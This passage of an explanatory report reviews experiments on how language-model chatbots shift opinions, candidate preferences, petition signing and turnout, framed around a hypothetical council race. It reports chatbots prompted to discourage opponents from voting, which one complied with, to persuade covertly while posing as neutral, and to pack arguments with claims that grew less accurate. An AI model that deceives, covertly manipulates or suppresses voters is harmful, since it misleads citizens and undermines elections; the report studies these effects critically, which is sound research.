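Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions. In the basic version, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. In the information version, they told it to lead with evidence and focus on "NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of". The average effect rose from 8.34 points with the basic version to 10.60 with the information version, a 27% increase.

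None of the other approaches did as well. Compared with the basic instruction, arguing like a professional debater added 1.26 points, and letting the model mix strategies freely added 1.37. Telling stories and pointing out that other people agreed made no difference. Tying the policy to the person's moral values did 0.78 points worse, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first listens at length to the person's views, did 1.53 points worse. Human canvassers have used deep canvassing with lasting success, and the results show only that these models used it badly. In a nine-minute chat, listening also leaves less time for arguing.

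To find out why the information instruction worked, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, which they call information density. The count would include "Reed voted to cut the night bus" but not "you deserve better". Instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness across all combinations of model, training and instruction, and for 75% among the commercial models.

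The researchers randomised the instructions but not the number of claims. The experiment therefore shows that the information instruction made the model more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the number of claims was the reason. The same instruction also told the model to use analogies, correct misconceptions, build a logical case and present its evidence with authority, and any of these might have helped. The correlation of 0.77 is also imprecise. It rests on only eight sets of instructions, and its margin of error runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

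Some results fit the theory badly. In the third experiment, models that appealed to what other people think made about 12 claims per conversation and models that argued like debaters made about 13, yet the debate-style models did roughly 2 points better. Claims about how many people support a policy may be less persuasive than claims about what the policy does.

Each extra claim also seems to add less as the number of claims grows. In that experiment, the information instruction produced about 17 more claims per conversation than the basic one. At 0.30 points each, those claims would have added more than 5 points, but the gain was 2.8.

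A later experiment comes closer to a direct test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

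The researchers then made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. That made it only as persuasive as the debaters, who by then had spent another eight hours studying how it had beaten them. Participants also rated the slower AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell only about half as much.

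The researchers randomly assigned participants to the slowed or the normal AI, so the restriction caused the loss. But it changed the length of the messages, the waiting time and the number of claims all at once. Long replies that arrive instantly may give people less chance to think of objections, or may just look impressive. In a statistical comparison, the number of claims was more closely linked to persuasion than the number of words, which supports the information theory but doesn't settle the matter.

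The number of claims doesn't fully explain the debaters' results. After coaching, they made between four and five claims per conversation, while the slowed AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters' individual claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have also persuaded people in some other way. Coaching had raised their count by only 1.6 claims, which may be why it didn't reliably make them more persuasive.

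In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 750 of the debates from Salvi and colleagues' data and rated each for its use of logic, emotion and authority. Logical appeals had no significant link with persuasion, and appeals to authority were linked to slightly less of it. This is weak evidence against the information theory, because a rating for logic is a much cruder measure than a count of claims.

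In a small experiment of their own, Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message. About half barely changed their opinion. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then moved partway back. An average shift of 9 points may therefore combine many people who barely moved with some who moved about 20 points. If most of the movement comes early, the twentieth claim may matter much less than the third.

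A cleaner test would hold length and speed constant and vary only the number of claims. Lin and colleagues came close to this in Canada and Poland by telling a model to argue without facts. Chen, Kalla and Le found that telling a model to supply information helps some models and hurts others. Dense information may also be less useful for getting people to act, for example by signing a petition. Supplying information seems to be a large part of how models change opinions about policy, but it is probably not the only part.

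### How accurate the claims are

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from their three experiments. GPT-4o picked out the claims, and a version of it with web search scored each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers assessed a sample of 198 messages, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the AI's. All of those messages came from the older GPT-4o, so the researchers didn't confirm that the checking works as well on models that write much denser messages.

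The results behind the overall figure vary widely. The table shows the figures for four commercial models in the third experiment. In each cell, the first number is for the other seven sets of instructions and the second is for the information instruction.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
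| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The information instruction made every model more persuasive and less accurate. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but it was also less accurate under either kind of instruction. The errors probably arise because a model asked for 28 facts on one policy runs out of well-documented ones and starts producing less reliable claims. If so, a council race might produce even more errors than national policy, because the training data will contain much less about Reed's voting record than about net zero.

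More persuasive models aren't always less accurate, though. Among the open-weight models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without hurting persuasion. Using the reward model did increase persuasion, but it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The conflict between persuasion and accuracy seems to come from particular ways of making a model persuasive, and a developer who cared about accuracy might be able to avoid much of it.

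The accuracy figures also varied between experiments. GPT-4.5's claims were 70% accurate in the second experiment and 81% accurate in the third, so a difference of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues again found wide variation in the 2026 experiments. Some of the newer models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

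To estimate what a determined influence actor could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personal details. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. The observed effect in these conversations averaged 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially opposed the policy. The conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

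### Does falsehood itself persuade?

More persuasive models make more false claims, but the false claims may not be what makes them persuasive. A model that makes more claims of every kind will also make more false ones. The researchers tested whether false claims increase persuasion by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. It became 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. But the test was weak, because the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

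They also compared all their combinations of model and instructions using an equation of this form:

change in opinion = a + b × (all claims) + c × (false claims)

Here b is what a true claim adds and b + c is what a false claim adds. A positive c would mean that false claims were more persuasive than true ones, but c was never reliably positive. In the third experiment b was 0.31 and c was −0.30, so a true claim was associated with an extra 0.31 points and a false one with almost none. Grok-3 fits that pattern. It made the most claims, but more than half of them were wrong under the information instruction, and it persuaded people less than GPT-4.5 did.

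In the 2026 experiments, by contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that the total number of claims predicted a persuader's success better than the number of accurate ones. Both results are correlations, and a model that makes many errors may be unpersuasive for other reasons. Neither result suggests that false claims persuade better than true ones.

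An influence actor therefore has little to gain from telling a model to lie, but also little reason to check what it writes, because people don't seem to notice errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. But nobody argued the other side in these conversations, whereas Reed's campaign would have twelve days to correct anything the Okafor bot got wrong about Reed's record.

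## How far does one conversation move a voter's choice of candidate?

A single conversation with a chatbot moved Canadian and Polish voters about five points out of 100 towards the chatbot's candidate. In the 2024 American presidential race, the average shift was only one or two points. Researchers followed up only with the American voters, a month or more later, and most of the change in ratings had disappeared by then.

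These results come from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment before each of the three elections and a fourth on a Massachusetts ballot measure.

### What happened in the conversations

In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump) and said whom they would vote for and how likely they were to vote. Half then named the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the other half named the personal quality they cared about most in a president. They explained their choice in writing and discussed it with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes, they answered the original questions again.

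The chatbot combined GPT-4o with a Perplexity model that searches the web. Its system prompt set two goals: move the participant towards its candidate, and make that candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely. The prompt also instructed it to be subtle, respectful and fact-based, and included the participant's rating, intended vote and chosen topic.

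The prompt suggested reasons for opponents to stay at home, including that one vote won't change the result, that abstaining can be a protest, and that people who feel torn may do better not to vote. The chatbot complied. In one message about the Supreme Court, it offered to explore why Trump might suit the participant and why their vote might not matter much. OpenAI's current rules forbid efforts to discourage voting.

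According to the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, as the paper was then called, American participants were told beforehand that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. Nature Asia (2025) reports instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which is hard to reconcile with those instructions. If participants believed the instructions, they may have trusted this chatbot more than voters would trust one that openly campaigned for Okafor.

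In Canada in 2025, 1,530 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. In Poland that year, 2,118 people talked with one that favoured either Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, or his conservative rival Karol Nawrocki. In both experiments, the conversations covered only policy issues, and the chatbots didn't try to discourage anyone from voting.

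### Ratings, votes and turnout

In all three elections, every participant talked with a partisan chatbot, so the researchers compared those who heard one side with those who heard the other. If each chatbot moves people 5 points in its own direction, the gap between the two groups is 10 points. The table shows these gaps under the standard instructions. The likelihood column covers only each candidate's own supporters.

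| Election | Candidate rating (points) | Stated vote (percentage points) | Stated likelihood of voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 | Harris 2.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 | Carney 0.5, Poilievre 1.6 (both within chance) |
| Poland | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 | Trzaskowski 4.4, Nawrocki −2.0 (within chance) |

The average effect of one conversation is half the rating gap. In Canada and Poland, that is about 5 points, which matches the change in people's ratings from before the conversation to after it (4.6 to 5.2 points for each of the four chatbots). In the United States, it is about 1.4 points, which makes the chatbot about as effective as one campaign advertisement. Vargiu and Nai put the American effect higher, at 2 to 3 points, which made the chatbot look about twice as effective as an advertisement.

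That average includes many people who already gave the chatbot's candidate the top rating and couldn't go higher. People who started on the other side moved further. The topic also seems to matter. The American gap was about 3.8 points for conversations on policy and about 1.9 for those on character, though the difference is only just larger than chance would explain.

Some people also changed how they said they would vote. After conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.13 percentage points, a net gain of about 25 people out of 1,174. After conversations with the pro-Trump chatbot, Trump's share rose by 1.41 points, a net gain of about 16 people out of 1,132. In Canada, the gains were 4.99 points for Carney and 7.20 for Poilievre.

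These before-and-after gains are smaller than the gaps in the table because each gap also includes the votes a candidate lost to the rival's chatbot. Harris's gap of 3.06 points combines the 2.13 she gained from her own chatbot with roughly 0.9 she lost to Trump's. The Polish figures of 9.48 and 6.25 are also gaps, so they aren't directly comparable with Carney's 4.99. They are for the first round of voting. When the researchers asked about a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, the gaps were 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki.

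The same subtraction suggests that few Americans switched directly from one candidate to the other. With the pro-Harris chatbot, Harris gained 2.1 points but Trump lost only about 0.8, so on balance more than half of her gain came from people who had planned to vote for a third candidate or not to vote. Winning one of these people changes the margin by one vote, half as much as a direct switch from Trump.

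The likelihood of voting was the hardest to change. American chatbots made their own candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote, mostly among those who had not already put their chances at 100%. Attempts to put opponents off voting had no detectable effect, which may reflect the study's design more than voters themselves. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper before writing about it, pointed out that the chatbot gave opponents a mixed message by praising its candidate and then advising them to stay at home.

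Among all Carney supporters in Canada, those who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot rated themselves only 0.5 points more likely to vote afterward than those who talked with the pro-Poilievre one. Carney supporters who began below 100% rated themselves 5.4 points more likely to vote after talking with the pro-Carney chatbot. That rise alone doesn't measure the chatbot's effect. A comparison group is necessary because people who give an unusually low answer once tend to give a higher one the next time, whatever happens in between.

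### Why the American effect was smaller

Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. The data fit this explanation. In the American experiment, people's earlier ratings and the chatbot they talked to accounted for 94% of the variation in their later ratings, and nearly all of that came from the earlier ratings. In Canada and Poland the figure was 79%. The conversations about character, which only the Americans had, explain part of the smaller American effect, but even the American policy conversations produced less than half of the Canadian gap.

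The Massachusetts experiment points the same way. In the week before the November 2024 election, about 500 residents discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, which few voters would have thought about for long. This experiment had a neutral control group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. The researchers divided participants by their starting views:

- Strong opponents who talked with a pro-legalisation chatbot ended up 14.8 points more supportive of the measure than strong opponents in the control group.
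- Strong supporters who talked with an anti-legalisation chatbot ended up 5.6 points less supportive than the control group.
- Among everyone else, the gap between those who heard the case for and those who heard the case against was 22.7 points.

The groups were small. Only 99 people were strong opponents, and the margin of error puts their result anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Still, a ballot measure was also easier to influence than a presidential race in field experiments on ordinary campaigning.

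A council election may be more like the ballot measure, since many voters know almost nothing about Okafor or Reed. But if the ballot paper gives their parties, voters can choose by party. None of these experiments involved a local candidate.

### How much was left a month later

Between 4 October and 2 November 2024, Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again, on average 41 days after the conversation. Of the original 2,306, 1,936 came back. To estimate how much of the effect had lasted, the researchers compared each person's immediate change with their change at the follow-up:

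rating later − rating before = a + b × (rating just after − rating before) + c × (rating before)

The value of b is 1 if the whole change lasts and 0 if none of it does. For candidate ratings, b was 0.34, so about a third of the change seemed to have lasted. That share drops to a quarter under the pessimistic assumption that the effect had vanished in everyone who didn't come back. For stated votes, b was 0.50 for Harris and 0.63 for Trump.

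These figures may be too high, because b can be above zero even if the chatbot had no lasting effect. Suppose someone's real preference is around 65, but they answer 60 the first time, perhaps out of haste. They then answer 65 after the conversation and again a month later. Under the equation, this would count as persuasion that lasted completely, although their preference never changed. Lin and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, but they assumed no such noise in people's answers before and just after the conversation.

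A more direct test is to compare the two groups at the follow-up, as the researchers did immediately after the conversation. By then the rating gap had shrunk to about 26% of its original size, or roughly 0.7 points, and could have been due to chance. The gap in stated votes for Harris was still 2.97 points, almost as large as at the start, while the gap for Trump was 0.04 points. A lasting effect on one candidate's vote but not the other's is hard to explain and may be noise.

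Persuasion about policy seems to last longer. The immigration chatbot that Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested still had more than half of its effect after five weeks. Americans who could recall something about the conversation did not keep detectably more of their change in opinion than those who recalled nothing.

### What happened without facts

In Canada and Poland, some participants talked with a chatbot instructed not to use facts. The rating gap was then 4.2 points instead of 10.0 in Canada, and 2.2 instead of 9.9 in Poland. The pro-Nawrocki chatbot even moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski.

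This fits the previous section's evidence on information density, but besides facts, the instruction banned rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking and any persuasion based on reasons. One referee called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing" and doubted that a model could write anything meaningful under it. The researchers responded by publishing examples, including one in which the chatbot compares Carney to a ship's captain in rough water and then to a skilled gardener. The experiment therefore shows that specific arguments persuade better than vague praise, but it can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the reasoning built on them.

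The Polish experiment also tested two other versions of the chatbot. One had to ignore the participant's concerns and make a generic case, which tested how much a chatbot gains by adapting to what people type, a question the British experiments left open. The gap fell by only 1.6 points, which could be chance, but the margin of error allows for a drop of as much as 6. The other version received no advice on how to persuade and did about as well as the one with detailed instructions, so an influence actor apparently doesn't need a clever prompt.

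The choice of model does not seem to matter much either. The researchers randomly assigned versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Llama in Canada, and GPT and DeepSeek in Poland, and found no reliable differences in persuasiveness. Even the open-weight models, DeepSeek and Llama, were about as persuasive as GPT, though the groups were too small to rule out differences of several points.

### Why the right-leaning chatbots made more false claims

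Lin and colleagues used a Perplexity model with web access to score the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot scored about 22 points lower than the pro-Harris one. The gap was widest in the opening message, at roughly 35 points, and shrank to about 9 by the last. Under the standard instructions, the pro-Poilievre chatbot scored about 2 points lower than its rival, and the pro-Nawrocki chatbot scored about 6 points lower than its own rival.

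The American gap also appeared when the researchers gave 400 participants' opening statements to 12 models other than GPT-4o. Every model's case for Trump was less accurate than its case for Harris, by 49 points on average.

The scoring could be biased, so the researchers had a Perplexity model rate 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had already assessed. The model's ratings correlated more strongly with the fact-checkers' average (0.79) than the fact-checkers' ratings did with one another (0.62). The researchers also showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with the model's verdicts, to about 800 people, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. On average, the participants agreed with every verdict.

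Even so, passages could score low for reasons other than false facts. The model gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, partly because it was subjective and one-sided. It gave 20 to a passage on Trump's support for school choice, partly because it left out what critics say. Campaign material is one-sided by nature, and marking it down for this could widen the gap if the checker finds more published criticism of one candidate. News articles are also easier to check than praise for someone's character. A stricter test would probably find an American result in the same direction, but its size might differ.

 

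The experiments don't identify the cause of this gap in accuracy. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia, point to imbalances in what the models "know". A model told to supply facts for a candidate may run short of accurate ones, or repeat false claims that were common in its training text. The gap also varies so much between countries that it may have more to do with Trump than with right-leaning candidates in general. The chatbots were equally accurate on both sides of the psychedelics issue.

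The less accurate chatbots were no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, 2025).

### What the referees objected to

One referee argued that people who sign up for surveys and agree to chat with an AI may be unusually open to new arguments, while real voters are distracted or cynical. Lin and colleagues accepted this and added a passage saying that getting voters to talk with a campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge, particularly the opposing side's supporters, who moved the most. They also acknowledged there that the effects were not much larger than those of traditional advertisements, especially in the United States.

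Another referee worried that a shift from 100 to 98 on the scale changes nobody's vote, and asked for an analysis of the people who crossed the midpoint. The researchers replied that stated votes had shifted by about 2 percentage points in the United States, and by about 10 in Canada and Poland among people who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate. This answers the main worry, because some people did change the vote they said they would cast, but it doesn't show who they were or what persuaded them, which the referee had also wanted to know.

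The lack of data on actual behaviour, such as turnout or donations, is harder to fix. The researchers explained that they had told participants about the chatbot's instructions before the election so that the study wouldn't affect real votes. Measuring the effect on votes would mean dropping this precaution and risking interference in the election. The researchers still maintained in the peer review file that such chatbots "could have a meaningful influence on election outcomes" if deployed at large scale. The evidence supports that claim only if voters have these conversations and vote the way they say they will.

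### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with advertisements from other people's experiments, which used different participants and questions. Chen, Kalla and Le made a fairer comparison by testing both in the same survey, although they tested persuasion on policies, not candidates. Their first experiment, in August 2025, included 12,988 Americans. Some participants talked with a chatbot about in-state tuition for illegal immigrants, some watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate on the same issue, and a placebo group watched something unrelated.

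The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots increased opposition to a $15 rate by 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to play, so the researchers took the result for a similar advertisement from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two samples, which gave an estimate of 5.9 points.

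The chatbots have a clear advantage per exposure, but the exposures weren't equally long. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, which would take two or three minutes to read, and the participant also spent time typing. The tuition video probably had more effect per minute. Length may also help to explain why the same research group's earlier chatbot, which wrote less than half as much, did no better than a three-minute video.

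The table shows each model's effect in the first experiment, in percentage points.

| Model | Tuition | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |

Most of the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance. Claude's lead is more convincing because it appeared again in a second experiment in November 2025. That experiment had 6,157 participants and used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5) alongside Grok 4. Each chatbot now argued against the participant's existing view, so the models had to defend both sides of each issue. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But the best and worst models in the table are only about 4 points apart on either issue, while every model did at least 6 points better on tuition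 than on the minimum wage.

Chen, Kalla and Le also reused, word for word, the information instruction that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments. Overall, it made no difference. In the first experiment, Claude's effect rose from 18.5 to 19.2 points, Gemini's from 16.4 to 18.2 and Grok's from 14.8 to 15.6, but each of these changes could be due to chance. GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. From both experiments together, the researchers conclude that the instruction makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT substantially less persuasive.

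It is unclear why. In Britain, the same prompt had made GPT-4.5 and two versions of GPT-4o more persuasive, so the problem can't be common to all of OpenAI's models. The American experiments covered only immigration and the minimum wage, while the British ones covered hundreds of political positions, and perhaps GPT-4.1 had little new to offer on two such familiar issues. An influence actor who copied the best British prompt into GPT-4.1 would have lost about a quarter of the model's persuasive effect.

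## Does a changed opinion become a political act?

A conversation with a chatbot can lead people to act politically as well as change their opinions. In British experiments, people who had just talked with a chatbot were far more likely to sign a real petition. But the instructions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. No published experiment appears to show that talking with a language model increases voter turnout.

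The main evidence comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They ran two experiments in the UK, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 people, some of whom took part in both. Each participant rated a petition and the organisation behind it, then chatted for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed the model to get the participant to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The petitions included one for proportional representation in parliament and others on facial recognition, asylum seekers' right to work and pig welfare.

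To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click the button. Telling the researchers "yes" didn't count. A control group chatted about something unrelated, such as recycling, and then got the same offer.

The chatbots raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a rise from about 21% to about 40%, which matches the second result. New instructions can't explain all of the improvement, because the effect also rose, from about 12 points to 16, with one set of instructions that the researchers used in both experiments. Newer models or different petitions may explain the rest.

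People also gave more money. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot gave an average of 8p more of it to the petition's organisation. They could also move other money they had raised, and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with that organisation. In the second experiment, the conversation made participants 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose the organisation for a 25p donation.

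Some of these effects might come simply from spending seven minutes on the subject, since the control group talked about something else. But the conversation itself does seem to matter. When the petition website Change.org added an AI tool that helps people write their petitions, the texts changed but the petitions did no better, according to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025).

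### The best arguments didn't win the most signatures

The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive chatbot, combining five models with three types of instruction. If people sign because the chatbot has changed their minds, the versions that raised support for the petition most should also have won the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between a version's effect on support and its effect on signatures. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

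With so few versions, the correlations are very uncertain. The correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions has a margin of error from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the correlation of 0.18 across eight versions could be anything from −0.60 to 0.79. Each version in the first experiment also had only about 430 participants, so the estimate of its effect on signing could be off by four or five points. If the true effects differed by only a point or two, chance would hide any pattern. The researchers write in one heading that changes in attitude and behaviour "are uncorrelated", which is a stronger claim than these numbers can support.

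The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot rather than individual people, so someone who changes their mind may still be more likely to sign than someone who doesn't.

The effect of telling a model to use facts is better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions to large groups. In the first experiment, telling models to argue from facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it increased signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the factual approach was again among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it won fewer signatures than any of the other seven.

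People's own reports of how much they had learned show the same split. In the first experiment, the versions that people said taught them most also raised support most (a correlation of 0.87), but they did no better on signing (−0.15). The margins of error for these two correlations don't overlap, even with only 15 versions, so this result is firmer than the 0.05. However, learning and support were both measured by questionnaire, and a pleasant conversation might raise both.

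All eight strategies in the second experiment increased signing. The weakest, giving people facts about the issue, raised it by 16.2 points. Leading people from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6 points, and helping them plan when, where and how they would act added 21.2. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from describing every strategy to the model and letting it choose. The other strategies included stirring people's emotions and asking them to imagine regretting doing nothing.

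The choice of strategy made much more difference to opinions, where the effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations and some could have been due to chance. An influence actor who wanted signatures and copied the most factual prompt would still get about two-thirds of the best result. Getting people into the conversation probably matters more than the choice of prompt.

### Persuasion and mobilisation

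Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people want, from mobilisation, which gets them to act on what they already want. Hackenburg and colleagues found signs of both. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it.

Supporters had less room to move up the scale, but the researchers checked for that and concluded that it didn't explain the split. Their analysis was exploratory, so another experiment should test it.

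If the split is real, it would help explain why facts did so little to get people to sign. A detailed case might bring a sceptic round to mild approval, which isn't enough to make them hand over an email address. A supporter may need only a nudge and a link, so a chatbot could win a lot of signatures without changing anybody's mind.

The Okafor group faces the same choice. It can try to win over Dana, who leans towards Reed, or look for someone like Sam, who prefers Okafor but usually forgets to vote. Persuading Dana would shift the margin twice as much as getting Sam to vote, but Sam is more likely to want to talk to Okafor's bot.

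The bot probably has to approach the two voters differently. If Dana always votes, choosing Okafor takes no more effort than choosing Reed, so the bot may only need to change Dana's opinion. Sam already prefers Okafor, so the bot has to get him to vote. The gap between opinion and action therefore matters much more for turnout than for the choice of candidate.

Opinions and turnout can move in opposite directions, so a study that measures only opinions can miss a drop in turnout. In *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, Cao and Athey (2024) report a field experiment with 14,000 voters before the 2022 US midterms, in which they told some voters how both parties oversee the election. Trust in the election rose by 5 percentage points, but turnout fell by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured voters felt less need to vote.

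### How a vote differs from a signature

Participants could sign the petition on the same screen straight after the conversation, but Dana has to wait twelve days. In their comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested action after a delay. They gave people a £1 bonus and had either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1, and neither conversation still had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

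Changes in opinion lasted slightly better. In the same project's policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An election bot's effect only has to last for days or weeks, but the researchers didn't measure donations at shorter intervals.

Voting is also secret. The organisation behind a petition receives the signer's name, but the Okafor group can't check how Dana voted. She could promise the bot her vote to end the conversation and then choose Reed. American voting records show who turned out, and some campaigns remind people of this to pressure them, but the records don't show whom anyone chose.

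Voting also takes effort. A voter may have to register, find the polling place and get there on a particular day. Many people do this out of habit at every election, so a chatbot can't increase turnout among them, and the rest may be hard to persuade to vote. The American chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters of the chatbot's candidate by only about 2 points, and the effect on actual turnout may be smaller because saying you will vote is easier than voting.

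### What a text message does to turnout

Ordinary text messages can raise turnout, but only slightly. The largest published experiment on them covered about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states before the 2018 US midterms. Katherine Haenschen and colleagues worked with Vote.org, a voter registration charity, to text some of these people at random, then checked the voter files to see who had voted. According to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026), the texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 25 extra votes for every 10,000 people.

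Haenschen found that texts increased turnout only if they mentioned Election Day and appealed to the social side of voting. Messages that just encouraged early voting led people to vote sooner but did not increase the number who voted.

Other tests found effects of about the same size. VoteAmerica's *2016 "cold" SMS GOTV test results* reports that texts with polling-place details raised turnout by 0.2 points. Texts that urged people to make a voting plan were apparently less successful, although planning was one of the best strategies for petitions. In *Examining voting spillover effects of text message reminders*, a Swedish experiment, a text raised turnout by 0.3 points, and by more among people who seldom vote.

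Comparing the 0.25 points for texts directly with the 19.7 points for petitions would be misleading. The first figure is an average over everyone the researchers tried to reach, including people who never opened the message, while everyone in the petition experiments was paid to have the conversation. If only one in five recipients read the text, the effect on those readers would be about 1.25 points. That is still far below 19.7, which suggests that getting someone to vote is much harder than getting them to sign a petition.

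### Has a chatbot ever raised turnout?

The closest thing to a field test predates today's language models. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020) studied Resistbot, a service that lets Americans contact Congress by text message. It found that reminding users to vote and telling them where and when raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Tests in 2018 found smaller gains. Resistbot provided the data and a small payment but had no right to review the paper.

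The 1.8-point effect is about seven times that of the 2018 texts. But these people had chosen to use a political chatbot, so they were probably more likely to read its messages and act on them. The bot also gave them a reminder and practical details rather than an argument, so the result is weak evidence of what a persuasive conversation would do.

Studies of newer chatbots have mostly relied on what people say about their voting, and the results are mixed:

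- Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californians a chatbot called BallotBot, which answered questions about the November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital voter guide. The chatbot's users could answer more in-depth questions, but it had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or on which way.
- Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that an AI voter guide made people in California and Texas more likely to say they intended to vote. The experiment had 2,474 participants.
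- Semra Sevi and colleagues tested a chatbot on nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who had no party. It improved their knowledge of where parties stood on the issues they cared about by about 13 points, but Macdonald (2026) reports little effect on party preference or voting intention.

All three chatbots were built to inform people, and one that pressed its users to vote might have a larger effect. The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* project planned a randomised trial of another informative chatbot for the November 2026 midterms, which would measure likelihood of voting among other outcomes.

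A proper test would assign conversations at random and then check the voter files. The difficulty is size. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each group needs roughly

people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

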